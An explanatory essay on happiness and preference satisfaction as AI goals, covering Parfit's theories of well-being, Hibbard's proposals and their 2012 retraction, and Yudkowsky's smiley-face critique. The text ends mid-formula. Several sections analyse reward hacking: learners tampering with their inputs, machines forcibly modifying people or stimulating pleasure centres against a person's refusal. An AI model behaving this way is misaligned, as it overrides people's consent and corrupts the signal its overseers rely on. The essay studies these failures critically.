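# Happiness and preference satisfaction as values for AI, with the proposals of Hibbard and Pearce

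## What does it mean to make well-being an AI's goal?

Well-being is what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Many people who work on AI hope that very capable machines will raise it, and some have proposed making it a machine's explicit goal. A machine with that goal needs some account of which lives go better than others, and philosophers have disagreed about this since Plato. An old answer is that well-being is happiness, and a newer one is that it is getting what one prefers. Bill Hibbard, an American computer scientist, proposed in 2001 that machines should value human happiness, but later withdrew the idea. The British philosopher David Pearce treats pleasure and pain as the measure of value for any future superintelligence.

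The word "for" in the definition matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that the serenity of a Vermeer painting is good in its way but isn't good *for* the painting. Giving money to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question.

A loosely defined goal can cause harm when a powerful AI pursues it literally. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, list some imagined cases. In one, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine with the goal "make us smile" paralyses everyone's face into a permanent grin. In another, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a machine with the goal of making all people happy kills everyone, because then nobody is unhappy. Aliman and Kester attribute part of the problem to the word "happy" and point to richer measures from psychology, such as one that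 covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. They also note that a machine with the goal of making all people "flourish" could still kill everyone.

### A novelist and a pill

Suppose a novelist has about two years of work left on a book. She writes most days, and writing makes her miserable, but she badly wants to finish. A safe pill would permanently make her content to abandon the book, and she would be glad she had taken it. After those two years, she would feel about as good with a finished book as she would if she had taken the pill, and nobody else has a stake in the matter. Would taking the pill be better for her?

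In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) divided theories of well-being into the three families that have become standard: hedonism, desire or preference theories, and objective list theories.

Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists only in pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on its intensity and duration. On that view, the novelist should clearly take the pill, because she escapes two years of misery and loses no pleasure later.

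Parfit doubted that pleasures share any one quality, since quenching a fierce thirst doesn't feel much like knowing that one's child is happy. He thought such experiences are alike in that the person having them wants them, so he described a variant of hedonism, preference-hedonism, which ranks experiences by how strongly a person prefers to have them. His extreme example is Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Preference-hedonism would also count against the pill if the novelist prefers the state of mind of someone struggling with a book to that of someone placid, but not if she hates the struggle and only wants the book.

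Either way, only experience counts. Robert Nozick challenged this with his experience machine, which gives a person whatever experiences she values most, such as that of writing a great novel, without her knowing that she is on it. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things as well as experience doing them. A hedonist can reply that this intuition itself promotes pleasure, since people who value activities for their own sake probably enjoy them more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at the thought experiment.

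According to preference theory, a person's life goes better when their preferences are satisfied, whether or not this feels good. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, but never hears of him again. If the stranger does recover, a theory that counts every preference implies that Parfit's own life has gone better, which he finds implausible. A more plausible version counts only preferences about one's own life. Even on this version, well-being depends on more than experience. Someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off if a friend lies to her, even if she never finds out.

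The novelist wants a finished book, and the pill would remove that desire without producing the book, so her present preferences favour refusing it, but the preferences she would have afterwards favour taking it. Parfit had a similar puzzle about whether to go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear*. If he would never regret either choice, a theory that counts only the preferences he ends up with implies that each evening would have been better than the other, which is a contradiction. His solution is to compare the strength of the preferences he would have in each alternative. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, the play gives him the better evening. Applied to the novelist, this method makes the answer depend on the pill's strength. It favours the book if the pill would leave her merely content, and the pill if it would make her fervently glad.

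Parfit also considers a drug that adds a desire. You wake each morning with an extremely strong wish for another injection, you have ample supplies, and neither the wish nor the injection is pleasant or painful. A theory that adds up all satisfied desires, which Parfit calls summative, implies that whoever made you an addict made you better off. He prefers a global theory, which counts only preferences about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. On that theory you are worse off, because you would still prefer not to be an addict. But the global theory doesn't settle the novelist's case, because the pill also changes what she wants from her whole life, so she wouldn't regret it.

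Perhaps, then, one should ask what the novelist would want with better information, clearer reasoning or more reflection. These are her idealised preferences. A standard example used to support them is an orphan who began training as a monk very young and now chooses the monastery over work outside as a cook or a gardener, with no idea what either life would be like. For the novelist, the answer depends on facts that she may not have. If the book will be good, and she would still want to write it after vividly imagining the next two years, she should refuse the pill. If the book is hopeless and she would recognise that, her better-informed self might advise giving up, with or without the pill. But on a desire theory, as the encyclopedia's entry on well-being points out, people benefit only from getting what they actually desire. If she would want the pill only after learning more, giving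 it to her now satisfies no desire of hers. Full information doesn't guarantee sensible-looking preferences either. John Rawls imagined someone who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and Parfit supposes that this man knows he could do important mathematics instead.

Objective list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whatever they want or enjoy. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity and the development of one's abilities, so most lists would probably favour finishing the book. List theorists think people don't want to be deceived because deception is bad for them, whereas preference theories hold that it is bad for them because they don't want it. Parfit did not choose between the theories, but he suggested a composite view, on which activities such as gaining knowledge are good for someone only if she also strongly wants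 to engage in them, and pleasure in many other things has no value. On this view, the pill would remove one of the two things that make her writing good for her, which is her strong desire to do it.

### Life satisfaction

Many studies of happiness ask people about their life satisfaction, which isn't quite the same as pleasure or preference satisfaction. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how her life is going, as distinct from how she feels at a given moment. The suffering artist in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011), for example, may be depressed and still wholeheartedly affirm her life. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron as saying that life satisfaction is an attitude, whereas preference satisfaction is a state of the world. A woman can therefore be satisfied with her life because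 she mistakenly thinks she has what she wants.

The judgement also depends on what someone considers a good enough life. A cancer patient may come to value gratitude and fortitude, and so be more satisfied than he was before the diagnosis, while still believing that he is worse off.

The pill could raise the novelist's score or leave it unchanged. If she is like the suffering artist, she already affirms her life, and the pill may add nothing. If the pill lowers her standards, her score goes up. A machine that compared her scores with and without the pill would then favour the pill, even though her life would have got worse by the standards she holds today.

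### Adding people together

So far the question has been what is good for one person. Utilitarianism is a further claim, about everyone. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, defines it as the view that the value of a state of affairs is the sum of individuals' well-being. For *n* people with well-being *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, it ranks outcomes by

*W* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*.

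Each *w* could stand for pleasure, for satisfied preferences or for a score on an objective list, and many utilitarians aren't hedonists. A hedonist about well-being can also reject the sum. She might give extra weight to the worst off, or think it wrong to hurt one person for small benefits to others.

### Two things called utility

Bentham used "utility" to mean usefulness, the property by which an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness" (quoted in Broome 1991, *Utility*). Economists later used the word for a number that represents what people choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish experienced utility, which is how good or bad something feels, from decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices.

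Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses either toaster indifferently. His choices give the toasters equal decision utility even though one of them hurts him.

People with normal memories do something similar. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a random half. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and the patients who had it rated the whole procedure better afterwards. Other experiments found that people generally choose to repeat the episode they remember most favourably, which may not be the one with the least pain. Kahneman and colleagues confine their analysis to situations in which someone has already judged, on other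 grounds, that felt experience is a relevant standard, and they don't conclude that pleasure is all that matters.

Broome sets out the exact definition of decision utility. A function *u* represents a person's preferences if *u*(*x*) is greater than *u*(*y*) exactly when she prefers *x* to *y*. Expected utility theory adds gambles. If she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then *u*(B) must lie halfway between *u*(A) and *u*(C), say at 1 if the others are 0 and 2. These equal steps in utility don't show that going from B to C improves her life as much as going from A to B, because C may be a far bigger improvement and she may dislike risk. The zero and the unit are also arbitrary, since *au* + *b*, for any positive *a*, represents her choices equally well. Multiplying one person's numbers by a thousand doesn't change the choices they describe, but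 it makes her dominate any sum that includes her. Adding people's utilities therefore requires some comparison between people that their separate choices don't provide.

### Utility functions, value learning and reward

A machine's utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the machine tries to make as high as it can. When the machine is uncertain what an action will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. The numbers might track people's pleasure, their preferences, or something unrelated to well-being, such as how many paperclips exist.

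Nobody knows how to write down such a rule for human well-being. The usual alternative is value learning, in which a machine infers what to pursue from evidence about people. In inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, the machine observes someone's behaviour and looks for the goals that would best explain it. A system that learned only from the amnesiac's choices about toasters would conclude that he doesn't mind shocks. Aliman and Kester have the same worry about large records of observed choices. They suggest starting from people's predictions of how a future would feel to them, and using virtual reality to improve those predictions, because people are also bad at forecasting their own feelings.

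Reinforcement learning trains a system to increase a numerical signal called reward. The system has a policy, which maps each situation to an action, and often a value function, which estimates the long-run reward that will follow from a situation. A common formula for long-run reward is *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

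Heather Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, claims that this method brings with it "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism". Act utilitarians judge each act by whether it produces more total good than the alternatives. Roff argues that they can't define "good" in terms of itself, so they need a non-moral signal of it. Classically they use pleasure and pain, while a reinforcement learner uses its reward signal. Both choose the act that they estimate will lead to the largest future total. Roff also finds the same failures in both. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that reinforcement learners will tamper with their own inputs if they get a realistic chance, and Roff thinks a hedonist offered Nozick's experience machine ought to do the same.

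The parallel holds for maximising, but it is much harder to find any hedonism. Reward is a number, and it need not involve any feeling. An engineer could reward a robot for keeping promises, and a robot that maximised kept promises would not be a hedonist in the usual sense. The zero point of reward can also be arbitrary. In a task that never ends, with discount factor γ, subtracting 100 from every reward lowers the value of every policy by 100/(1 − γ), so the best policy doesn't change. Kahneman and colleagues argue that experience has a natural zero, the point that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and whether an experience falls above or below it matters a great deal to the creature having it.

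The best support for Roff may come from the same paper, which describes pleasure as a "go" signal that keeps an animal doing what it is doing, and pain as a "stop" signal. Reward plays a related role in training. But that doesn't show that the learner feels anything similar, and Roff herself grants that it has no moral sentiments, only a signal and an instruction to maximise it. Even if a future machine did enjoy its rewards, it would be maximising only its own enjoyment, while a utilitarian counts everyone's.

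Roff also makes a historical argument that the utility of decision theory descends from Bentham's and keeps its content. She is right about the descent, but on Broome's account the content changed, and the toasters show how far the two concepts of utility can diverge. Her argument still offers a useful warning. Anyone who ties a reward to a sign of human well-being has made an ethical choice, and the system will push that sign as high as it can. If the designers pick smiles or cheerful voices, their choice does make the machine pursue something like hedonism.

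### Paternalism and the tyranny of the majority

Even if hedonism is true and the pill would be good for the novelist, it doesn't follow that anyone may slip it into her coffee. That would be paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices, without her consent, for her own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the good of a competent adult is never sufficient reason to coerce her, though preventing harm to others can be. One can hold a demanding theory of what is good for people and still forbid all paternalism; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill came close to doing so. A benevolent person may hold back because she believes such interference is wrong. A machine that maximises well-being and nothing else has no such restraint unless its designers add one, so it would treat the novelist's refusal only as an obstacle to a higher score.

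The tyranny of the majority is a collective decision that serves most people by imposing serious losses on a minority. Alexis de Tocqueville gave the classic description in *Democracy in America* (1835), where he feared what an unrestrained majority might do. Mill added that public opinion can oppress people even without laws. Adding up everyone's well-being can justify the same kind of decision. If a policy gives ten million people one unit of well-being each and takes 5,000 units from each of a thousand others, the total still rises by five million. Rights might protect the thousand, but Mill based rights on general utility, and Roff objects that this makes them depend on whatever the majority happens to find important.

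An AI that acts for millions of people applies one measure of well-being to all of them, so an error in the measure affects everyone. Most of them will never have agreed to it. A doctor with mistaken views about well-being treats one patient at a time, and the patient can leave. The AI also has to weigh people's interests against each other, since many of its decisions, such as who gets the next hospital bed or which town gets the new road, help some people at the expense of others.

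## How did Hibbard propose to make machines value happiness, and why did he withdraw the idea?

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) predicted that people would build intelligent machines within about a century, and far more intelligent ones soon afterwards. He thought the number of people these machines could know would set them apart. Early humans could keep up relationships with perhaps 150 to 200 others, whereas a super-intelligent machine could talk with billions of people at once and understand how they all affect one another. That would give it great power over them, and Hibbard wanted it to love them all unconditionally.

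### The 2001 proposal

Hibbard preferred choosing a machine's values to giving it laws like those of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being. He thought that laws are always ambiguous and take judgement to apply, and he imagined a super-intelligent machine hunting for loopholes like a very good lawyer. Animals have built-in values, such as eating and avoiding pain, which reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. A learning machine also needs values to learn from, and its designers can choose them.

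Hibbard's proposal had three steps. Engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They then build this learned recognition permanently into more capable machines as their reward, so that human happiness reinforces what a machine does and human unhappiness discourages it. Finally, the capable machines learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and these predictions become part of their reward. A machine could then be rewarded for giving a child a painful vaccination. Hibbard would also have let predictions of health and wealth count towards the reward.

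Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. He warned against making the machine maximise a single number such as average happiness. If four people score 8, 8, 8 and 0, their average is 6, and it rises to 8 if the unhappy one dies. He wanted the machine to resemble a mother who values each of her children and puts her effort where it is needed. He also thought it very dangerous to give the machine any interests of its own. Even a wish to be with the people it loves could lead it to force its company on them, so he suggested rewarding it when people want to be with it.

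### Whose machines?

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, recalled that the column was mainly about politics and described the technical solution only informally. The political problem was that whoever builds a powerful machine gets to choose its values. Hibbard (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, expected that without public control, corporations would build machines that valued profit, and governments would build ones that valued political and military power.

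Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, compared such machines with corporations that do things that would horrify their own shareholders if they saw them up close, such as a multinational mining company whose operations poison people living near its mines. Companies at least employ people, who have some compassion, but a super-intelligent agent that valued only profit would have none. Hibbard also worried about rich individuals, some of whom already have nearly a million times the wealth of an average person. If they could buy intelligence in proportion to their wealth and live indefinitely, he thought they would eventually own and rule the world.

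The technologist Bill Joy had called for a ban on intelligent machines. Hibbard thought a ban would fail because people would find wealth without work too tempting. He instead proposed regulation, similar to the safety rules for cars and household chemicals, that would require every intelligent machine to love all humans. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) added international treaties, public money to help regulated projects outcompete illegal ones, and a broad political movement to demand these measures.

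In the same paper, Hibbard explains that experts could try to write a complicated formula for human well-being, but he thought it showed more respect for freedom to let each person express their own well-being by being happy or unhappy. The way the proposal failed is therefore somewhat ironic, since he meant the reward to protect people from having somebody else's idea of a good life imposed on them.

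### Revisions from 2002 to 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), was an early critic. In December 2002 he argued on a mailing list that a simple system driven by reinforcement would soon break down if it could modify itself. Reinforcement changes a system's goals, and a system pursuing its current goals has a reason to delete anything that might change them.

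Hibbard (2002), in *Re: FAI and SSSM*, replied that Yudkowsky was imagining too crude a learner. He argued that a good learner has to work out which of its past actions led to a reward, a problem researchers call credit assignment. That requires a model of the world, which the learner can also use to plan for people's long-term happiness. This is a reasonable defence of reinforcement learning as a route to intelligence, but it doesn't show that the machine will leave its source of reward alone, because the machine can use the same model to predict what would happen if it interfered with that source.

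Hibbard made the first big change to the design in 2004. A recogniser with fixed standards would go out of date, especially if technology changed people's bodies and minds, so he wanted the machine to keep learning. One set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when humans agreed with its classifications. Another set would learn how to act, and would be rewarded when people were happy by the recogniser's current standards.

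The arrangement is slightly circular, because the machine counts agreement only from beings it currently recognises as human, and that agreement then shapes what it recognises as human. Hibbard thought people were in much the same position, since they too keep learning to read the expressions of others whose reactions matter to them.

In the 2004 paper, Hibbard also wanted the machine to weigh long-term happiness heavily, which means a discount factor γ close to 1. Otherwise it might give people immediate pleasure and make them miserable later. Human happiness would be the only reward for its actions in the world. Accurate prediction would be rewarded too, but only in the processes that built its internal model. In 2005 he noticed that a machine might still improve its predictions by taking resources that people need, so he allowed it more computing power only when it predicted a net gain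 in human happiness.

Also in 2005, he replaced happiness in general with the expression of "long-term life satisfaction". One reason was the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox of hedonism, that people find happiness through a purpose beyond their own pleasure, not by chasing immediate pleasure. Hibbard also drew on the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's review of two traditions in well-being research. The hedonic tradition studies pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and the eudaimonic tradition studies meaning, self-realisation and how fully a person is functioning.

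Hibbard wrote that psychologists disagree about how to define well-being but are all looking for the causes of long-term life satisfaction. This overstates their agreement. Researchers often count life satisfaction as part of hedonic well-being, alongside good and bad moods. Those who study eudaimonic well-being ask about qualities such as autonomy and personal growth, which a very satisfied person may lack.

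By 2008 Hibbard had turned the proposal into a social contract. Any machine or enhanced human that gained much more than normal human intelligence would, in exchange, have to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. The machine would learn to classify people and their emotions according to the general human consensus, and would keep updating those classifications as the consensus changed.

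The most compact version of the proposal comes from the middle of this period. Yudkowsky had criticised the 2001 column, and Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, a message of 7 June to the same mailing list, asked him to aim at something stronger. A fair test, he wrote, would assume a superintelligence that meets six conditions:

1. It recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning how to do so as humans evolve.
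2. It gives people who have died the unhappiest possible score, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people.
3. It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that doesn't motivate it simply to increase or reduce their number.
4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrates on helping unhappy people.
5. It has a model of every human and of what produces long-term happiness in each of them.
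6. It has a model of how humans interact and how this affects the happiness of each.

This list again includes averaging happiness across people, although Hibbard had warned against this in 2001. The rule about the dead makes averaging safer, because an unhappy person's death can no longer raise the average.

### The smiley-face argument

The thread had begun when Yudkowsky asked for comments on a draft chapter for a book about global catastrophes. In the chapter, he quoted the 2001 passage about faces, voices and body language as an example of technical failure, and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied on 5 June that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could build recognition of human expressions more accurate than any person's, and that it would certainly not be fooled by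 molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2008) answered in *Magical Categories*, starting with a story that he admits may not be true. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of them, and found that it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tried it on new photos, and it did no better than chance. The researchers' tank photos had all come from cloudy days and their other photos from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

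He applies this to a hypothetical training set of three photos of smiles, labelled positive, and some photos of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The concept "smiling human face" fits all the examples, but so does "anything shaped like a smile", which also covers a molecular smiley face. No photo in the set rules out either concept, because none shows a molecular smiley face.

An enormous number of concepts fit the labelled photos. A 256 × 256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are *N* = 2^65,536 possible images. A concept sorts each of them into "smile" or "not a smile", so there are 2^*N* possible concepts. Each labelled photo rules out half of the remaining concepts, so after *n* different photos there are still 2^(*N* − *n*). Even a billion photos would hardly matter, since *N* has nearly 20,000 digits. What the machine learns therefore depends on its inductive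 bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some generalisations over others.

Yudkowsky replies to the charge of contradiction that telling two things apart is different from putting them in different categories. Any computer can tell a photo of a tank from a photo of an empty forest because the pixels differ, but it won't necessarily sort photos by whether they contain tanks. In the same way, a superintelligence could see every difference between a person and a molecular smiley and still count both as smiles, if that is how its reward works. Yudkowsky (2006) had made this point more bluntly on the mailing list, arguing that the AI is the code, so nobody hands it the code to check for mistakes and give back.

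Later correction might not help either. A young, weak AI can't make molecular smileys, so its trainers can't frown at them. Once it can make them, the reward from a vast number of tiny faces outweighs any number of frowns.

People themselves have to work out what they think about some new cases. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. Training a machine on any number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help it with her case, because nobody then was on life support and the relevant moral considerations played no part in labelling the pictures.

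The essay also raises an objection that would hold even if the machine had exactly the right concept of a smile. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work well. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem for the 2004 version, in which human agreement defines happiness. That machine could mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

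In its 2006 form, Hibbard's reply about accuracy only partly answers the objection about many concepts. The 2001 plan takes the recogniser from "relatively simple machines", so the intelligence of the finished system doesn't correct it. The 2004 version answers the objection better. On 15 June Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize as accurately as any human". He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. People agree that a molecular smiley isn't a human being, so the machine would learn that too.

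That seems right for a machine whose human teachers can still correct it, though not for cases like Schiavo's, where there is no consensus to learn. It also assumes that the agreement comes from real people. Yudkowsky had asked on 12 June what would stop the machine from counting tiny molecular loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" as agreement, and appealing to agreement again can't answer that question.

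Accuracy does not answer the objection about force. Another possible answer is that Hibbard asked for happiness as shown in faces, voices and body language, not for smiles alone, and a good recogniser would see that a person with a wired-up face was in agony. But a machine can also force happiness on people, as someone else on the mailing list was already pointing out.

### The exchange about pleasure centres

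Robin Lee Powell had read the six conditions and thought they failed at once, because the machine could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. On 8 June Hibbard replied that there is a kind of happiness other than drug-induced ecstasy, and referred him to Ryan and Deci and to long-term life satisfaction. Powell answered that permanently stimulated pleasure centres were long-term life satisfaction, and that if they weren't, the machine could stimulate the "satisfaction centers" instead.

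Counting long-term happiness does not prevent the problem, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the machine scores a woman's happiness each day on a scale from −10 to 10, and her fairly good life scores 4. She refuses to have her pleasure centres switched on. If the machine operates anyway, she scores −10 that day and 10 every day after. Ignoring her eventual death, and discounting each successive day by a factor γ, leaving her alone is worth 4/(1 − γ) and operating is worth −10 + 10γ/(1 − γ).

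| Discount factor | Leave her alone | Operate |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 8 | 0 |
| γ = 0.999 | 4,000 | 9,980 |

Unlike the short-sighted machine, the far-sighted one operates on her. Hibbard had made his machine far-sighted to stop it from pandering to immediate pleasure, but a far-sighted machine also gives almost no weight to one terrible day.

Hibbard would have rejected the score of 10. Most people, he told Powell, wouldn't recognise someone with permanently stimulated pleasure centres as satisfied with life. They see satisfaction in people who are active and sociable and have love, meaningful work and interesting conversation, and the machine would learn to do the same. This answer deals with crude stimulation, but it replaces the woman's own judgement of her life with other people's idea of a satisfied life. The machine would give a contented hermit a low score. The answer also fits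 poorly with Hibbard's reason for choosing happiness, which was to let each person express their own well-being.

Hibbard had appealed to preferences in an earlier message, asking why the machine, which understood people so well, would do something to them that Powell could clearly see they would not want. Powell answered that he cares about what people say they want, whereas the machine cares only about what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is a very important part of how they express their emotions.

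Powell's argument is stronger. The six conditions don't forbid the machine to act against someone's wishes. Her refusal matters only as evidence about how happy she is or will be, and the machine may have better evidence. If it correctly predicts that she will be delighted afterwards, overriding her refusal reduces its reward only briefly. Hibbard thought the operation would be wrong, apparently because she didn't want it, but he hadn't made the reward depend on what she wanted. He did say that a superintelligence might need other motives. He also hoped that extreme sympathy and long experience of people would produce a moral system in the machine, as he thought they do in human beings.

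### The retraction of 2012

In September 2012 Hibbard published a short note withdrawing the idea, covering the publications of 2001, 2004 and 2008. He wrote that the AI would maximise its reinforcement by modifying humans so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He described this error as one example of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter had identified in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in 2011. When a machine raises its score by altering the people whose reactions or judgements produce that score, Hibbard calls this "corrupting the reward generator".

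The novelist's pill is a mild case. A machine designed to satisfy her could help her finish the book, which would take two years and might not work, or give her the pill, which would take a moment. If the pill leaves her sincerely and permanently content, the machine has correctly recognised her satisfaction. When a machine has billions of people to satisfy, it will often be easier to change what they want than to change the world to suit them.

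None of the six conditions helps. An accurate recogniser would correctly classify the altered people as satisfied, and the machine could use its detailed model of each person to choose the alteration. Extra weight on unhappiness would only make it alter the most miserable people first. In the later versions, human agreement determines what counts as satisfaction, so the machine could also alter people's idea of a satisfied life until they agreed with whatever it found easiest to provide. Even Hibbard's list of love, work and conversation could be changed this way.

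In the note, Hibbard still calls the smiley-face claim an error, and says that admitting the true error makes the whole argument moot. He is partly right to separate the two, because a better recogniser might prevent molecular smileys, but no improvement in recognition would protect people from being made easy to satisfy. But Yudkowsky had argued in the same essay that a perfect concept wouldn't prevent force, and people with wired-up faces have been modified too. Powell's version, raised six years before the note, was even closer to the error Hibbard admitted, since it involved real happiness. Hibbard's replacement design, presented the same year as the note in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, was meant to remove the machine's motive for modifying people.

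### The argument since large language models

Large models now classify human concepts far better than anything Hibbard or Yudkowsky could have pointed to in 2006. A current language model can distinguish a molecular smiley face from a happy person, which makes parts of Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* look dated. He mocked the idea that a neural network could learn a concept from some examples, asking why nobody programmed a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. In 2016 the AI company DeepMind did something similar for the game of Go. One of its networks, trained on human games and then on games against itself, won 85% of its games against a strong conventional program without looking ahead. But games are an easy case because the rules determine who has won, so a machine can generate as many correctly labelled games as it needs. Nobody can generate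 labelled examples of human happiness this way.

In 2022, people on LessWrong, a discussion site founded by Yudkowsky, argued about what the smiley-face example was meant to prove. Some read it as a prediction that a machine trained in Hibbard's way would learn a shallow concept, something like "smiles", and thought deep learning had made that prediction look wrong. Others said Yudkowsky had always expected a superintelligence to understand perfectly well what people mean by happiness, and took his point to be that it wouldn't care.

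Knowing a concept is different from being motivated by it, and in Hibbard's design the two depend on separate parts of the machine. Its model of the world may contain an excellent concept of happiness, but only the recogniser produces reward. If the recogniser has a poor concept, the machine can know this and still have no reason to do anything about it. But the essay supports the first reading more than Yudkowsky's defenders allowed. It calls the real problem "one of communication", which means getting the boundaries of a category across to the AI. If training examples can do that, at least one of the difficulties described in 2008 is smaller than it seemed.

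Matthew Barnett took up this point in 2023, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. The language model GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions and act within moral constraints fairly well, and people had been asking whether Yudkowsky and others at MIRI should now think alignment easier than they had expected. Barnett thought GPT-4 suggested that it was easier than MIRI had argued to specify human values, which means getting them into a form that people can inspect and use, such as a function that rates outcomes. This is separate from whether an AI would care about such a function. Barnett insisted that he wasn't accusing MIRI of having thought AIs would fail to understand human values.

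Some readers agreed that there had been a real change of view. Around 2007, they recalled, it had seemed that only a superintelligence could extract even roughly correct human values, and by then it would be too late to use them. Others replied that roughly correct values aren't good enough. A language model's judgements may be sensible about situations people commonly discuss, but a powerful optimiser searches for the situations that score highest, and these may be very strange. Similarly, image classifiers can do very well on ordinary photographs and still fail badly on images designed to fool them.

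A system trained on smiles need not end up wanting smiles. It may acquire some other goal that happened to go with smiles during training, or several such goals. This casts doubt on Yudkowsky's picture of a galaxy full of tiny smiley faces, which assumes that the system will pursue whatever its recogniser responds to. It also casts doubt on Hibbard's picture of a loving machine, which makes the same assumption about happiness.

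Someone reviving Hibbard's proposal today could use a language model to recognise happiness. The model would probably reject both the molecular smileys and the permanently stimulated pleasure centres. If it kept learning from human agreement, as Hibbard wanted from 2004 onwards, the machine could still corrupt it by altering the humans. Freezing the model would prevent that, but it would also mean going back to the hard-wired standard of 2001, with whatever mistakes it contained. The machine could also still alter people until they met that standard.

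## What did Hibbard put in place of happiness?

In Hibbard's replacement design, the machine predicts what might follow from each of its possible actions, then works out how people, as they are now, would rate the results. There are far too many possible futures to ask real people about, so the machine gets the ratings from detailed models of people. Hibbard set out the design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) and expanded it in a book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

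Hibbard didn't think people could simply write their values down. He cited an experiment in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed a man the photo he had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they preferred it. Hibbard also noted that translation programs that learned from huge samples of real language did better than programs that followed linguists' rules. He expected the same to hold for values, but only a powerful AI could learn human values accurately, and such an AI isn't safe until it has learned them.

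### One agent watches and another acts

Hibbard answers this by using two agents. The first only observes people and their surroundings, for as long as its designers choose, and then reports a model of the world. The model is a program that predicts what will happen next, including what each person would say if asked a question. Among all possible programs *q*, the agent picks the one with the highest value of

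P(*h* | *q*) × 4^(−|*q*|),

where *h* is everything it has observed and |*q*| is the length of the program in bits. The first factor is the probability that the program would have produced those observations, and the second favours short programs. A program that is ten bits longer than its rival has to make the observations about a million times more likely.

The first agent has to observe an AI's actions to learn how people respond to them, but Hibbard doesn't let it act. Instead, he uses surrogates, simpler agents that each talk with one person and never with each other, so none learns enough about society to threaten it. He then proves that the first agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else, because its score depends only on past observations, which no report can change, and it doesn't predict what people will do with the model. The proof looks right, but it doesn't cover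 the surrogates. They have to be both safe and about as intelligent as people, and Hibbard doesn't explain how to build them.

The second agent uses the model to choose actions. It predicts the futures each action might lead to and asks each modelled person, in ordinary language, to rate them from 0 to 1. It combines everyone's ratings into one score, adds up the scores over time, and takes the action with the highest expected total. Hibbard argued that every sane person would rate human extinction close to 0, so the machine would not cause it, or anything else a large majority abhors. That follows only if the machine's predictions and modelled people are accurate. Hibbard conceded that no computer in this universe could calculate his equations exactly, so a real machine would have to approximate them.

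### Which self gives the rating

In the first version of the formula, person *d* rates a possible future as

u_d(z')(h_d(z')).

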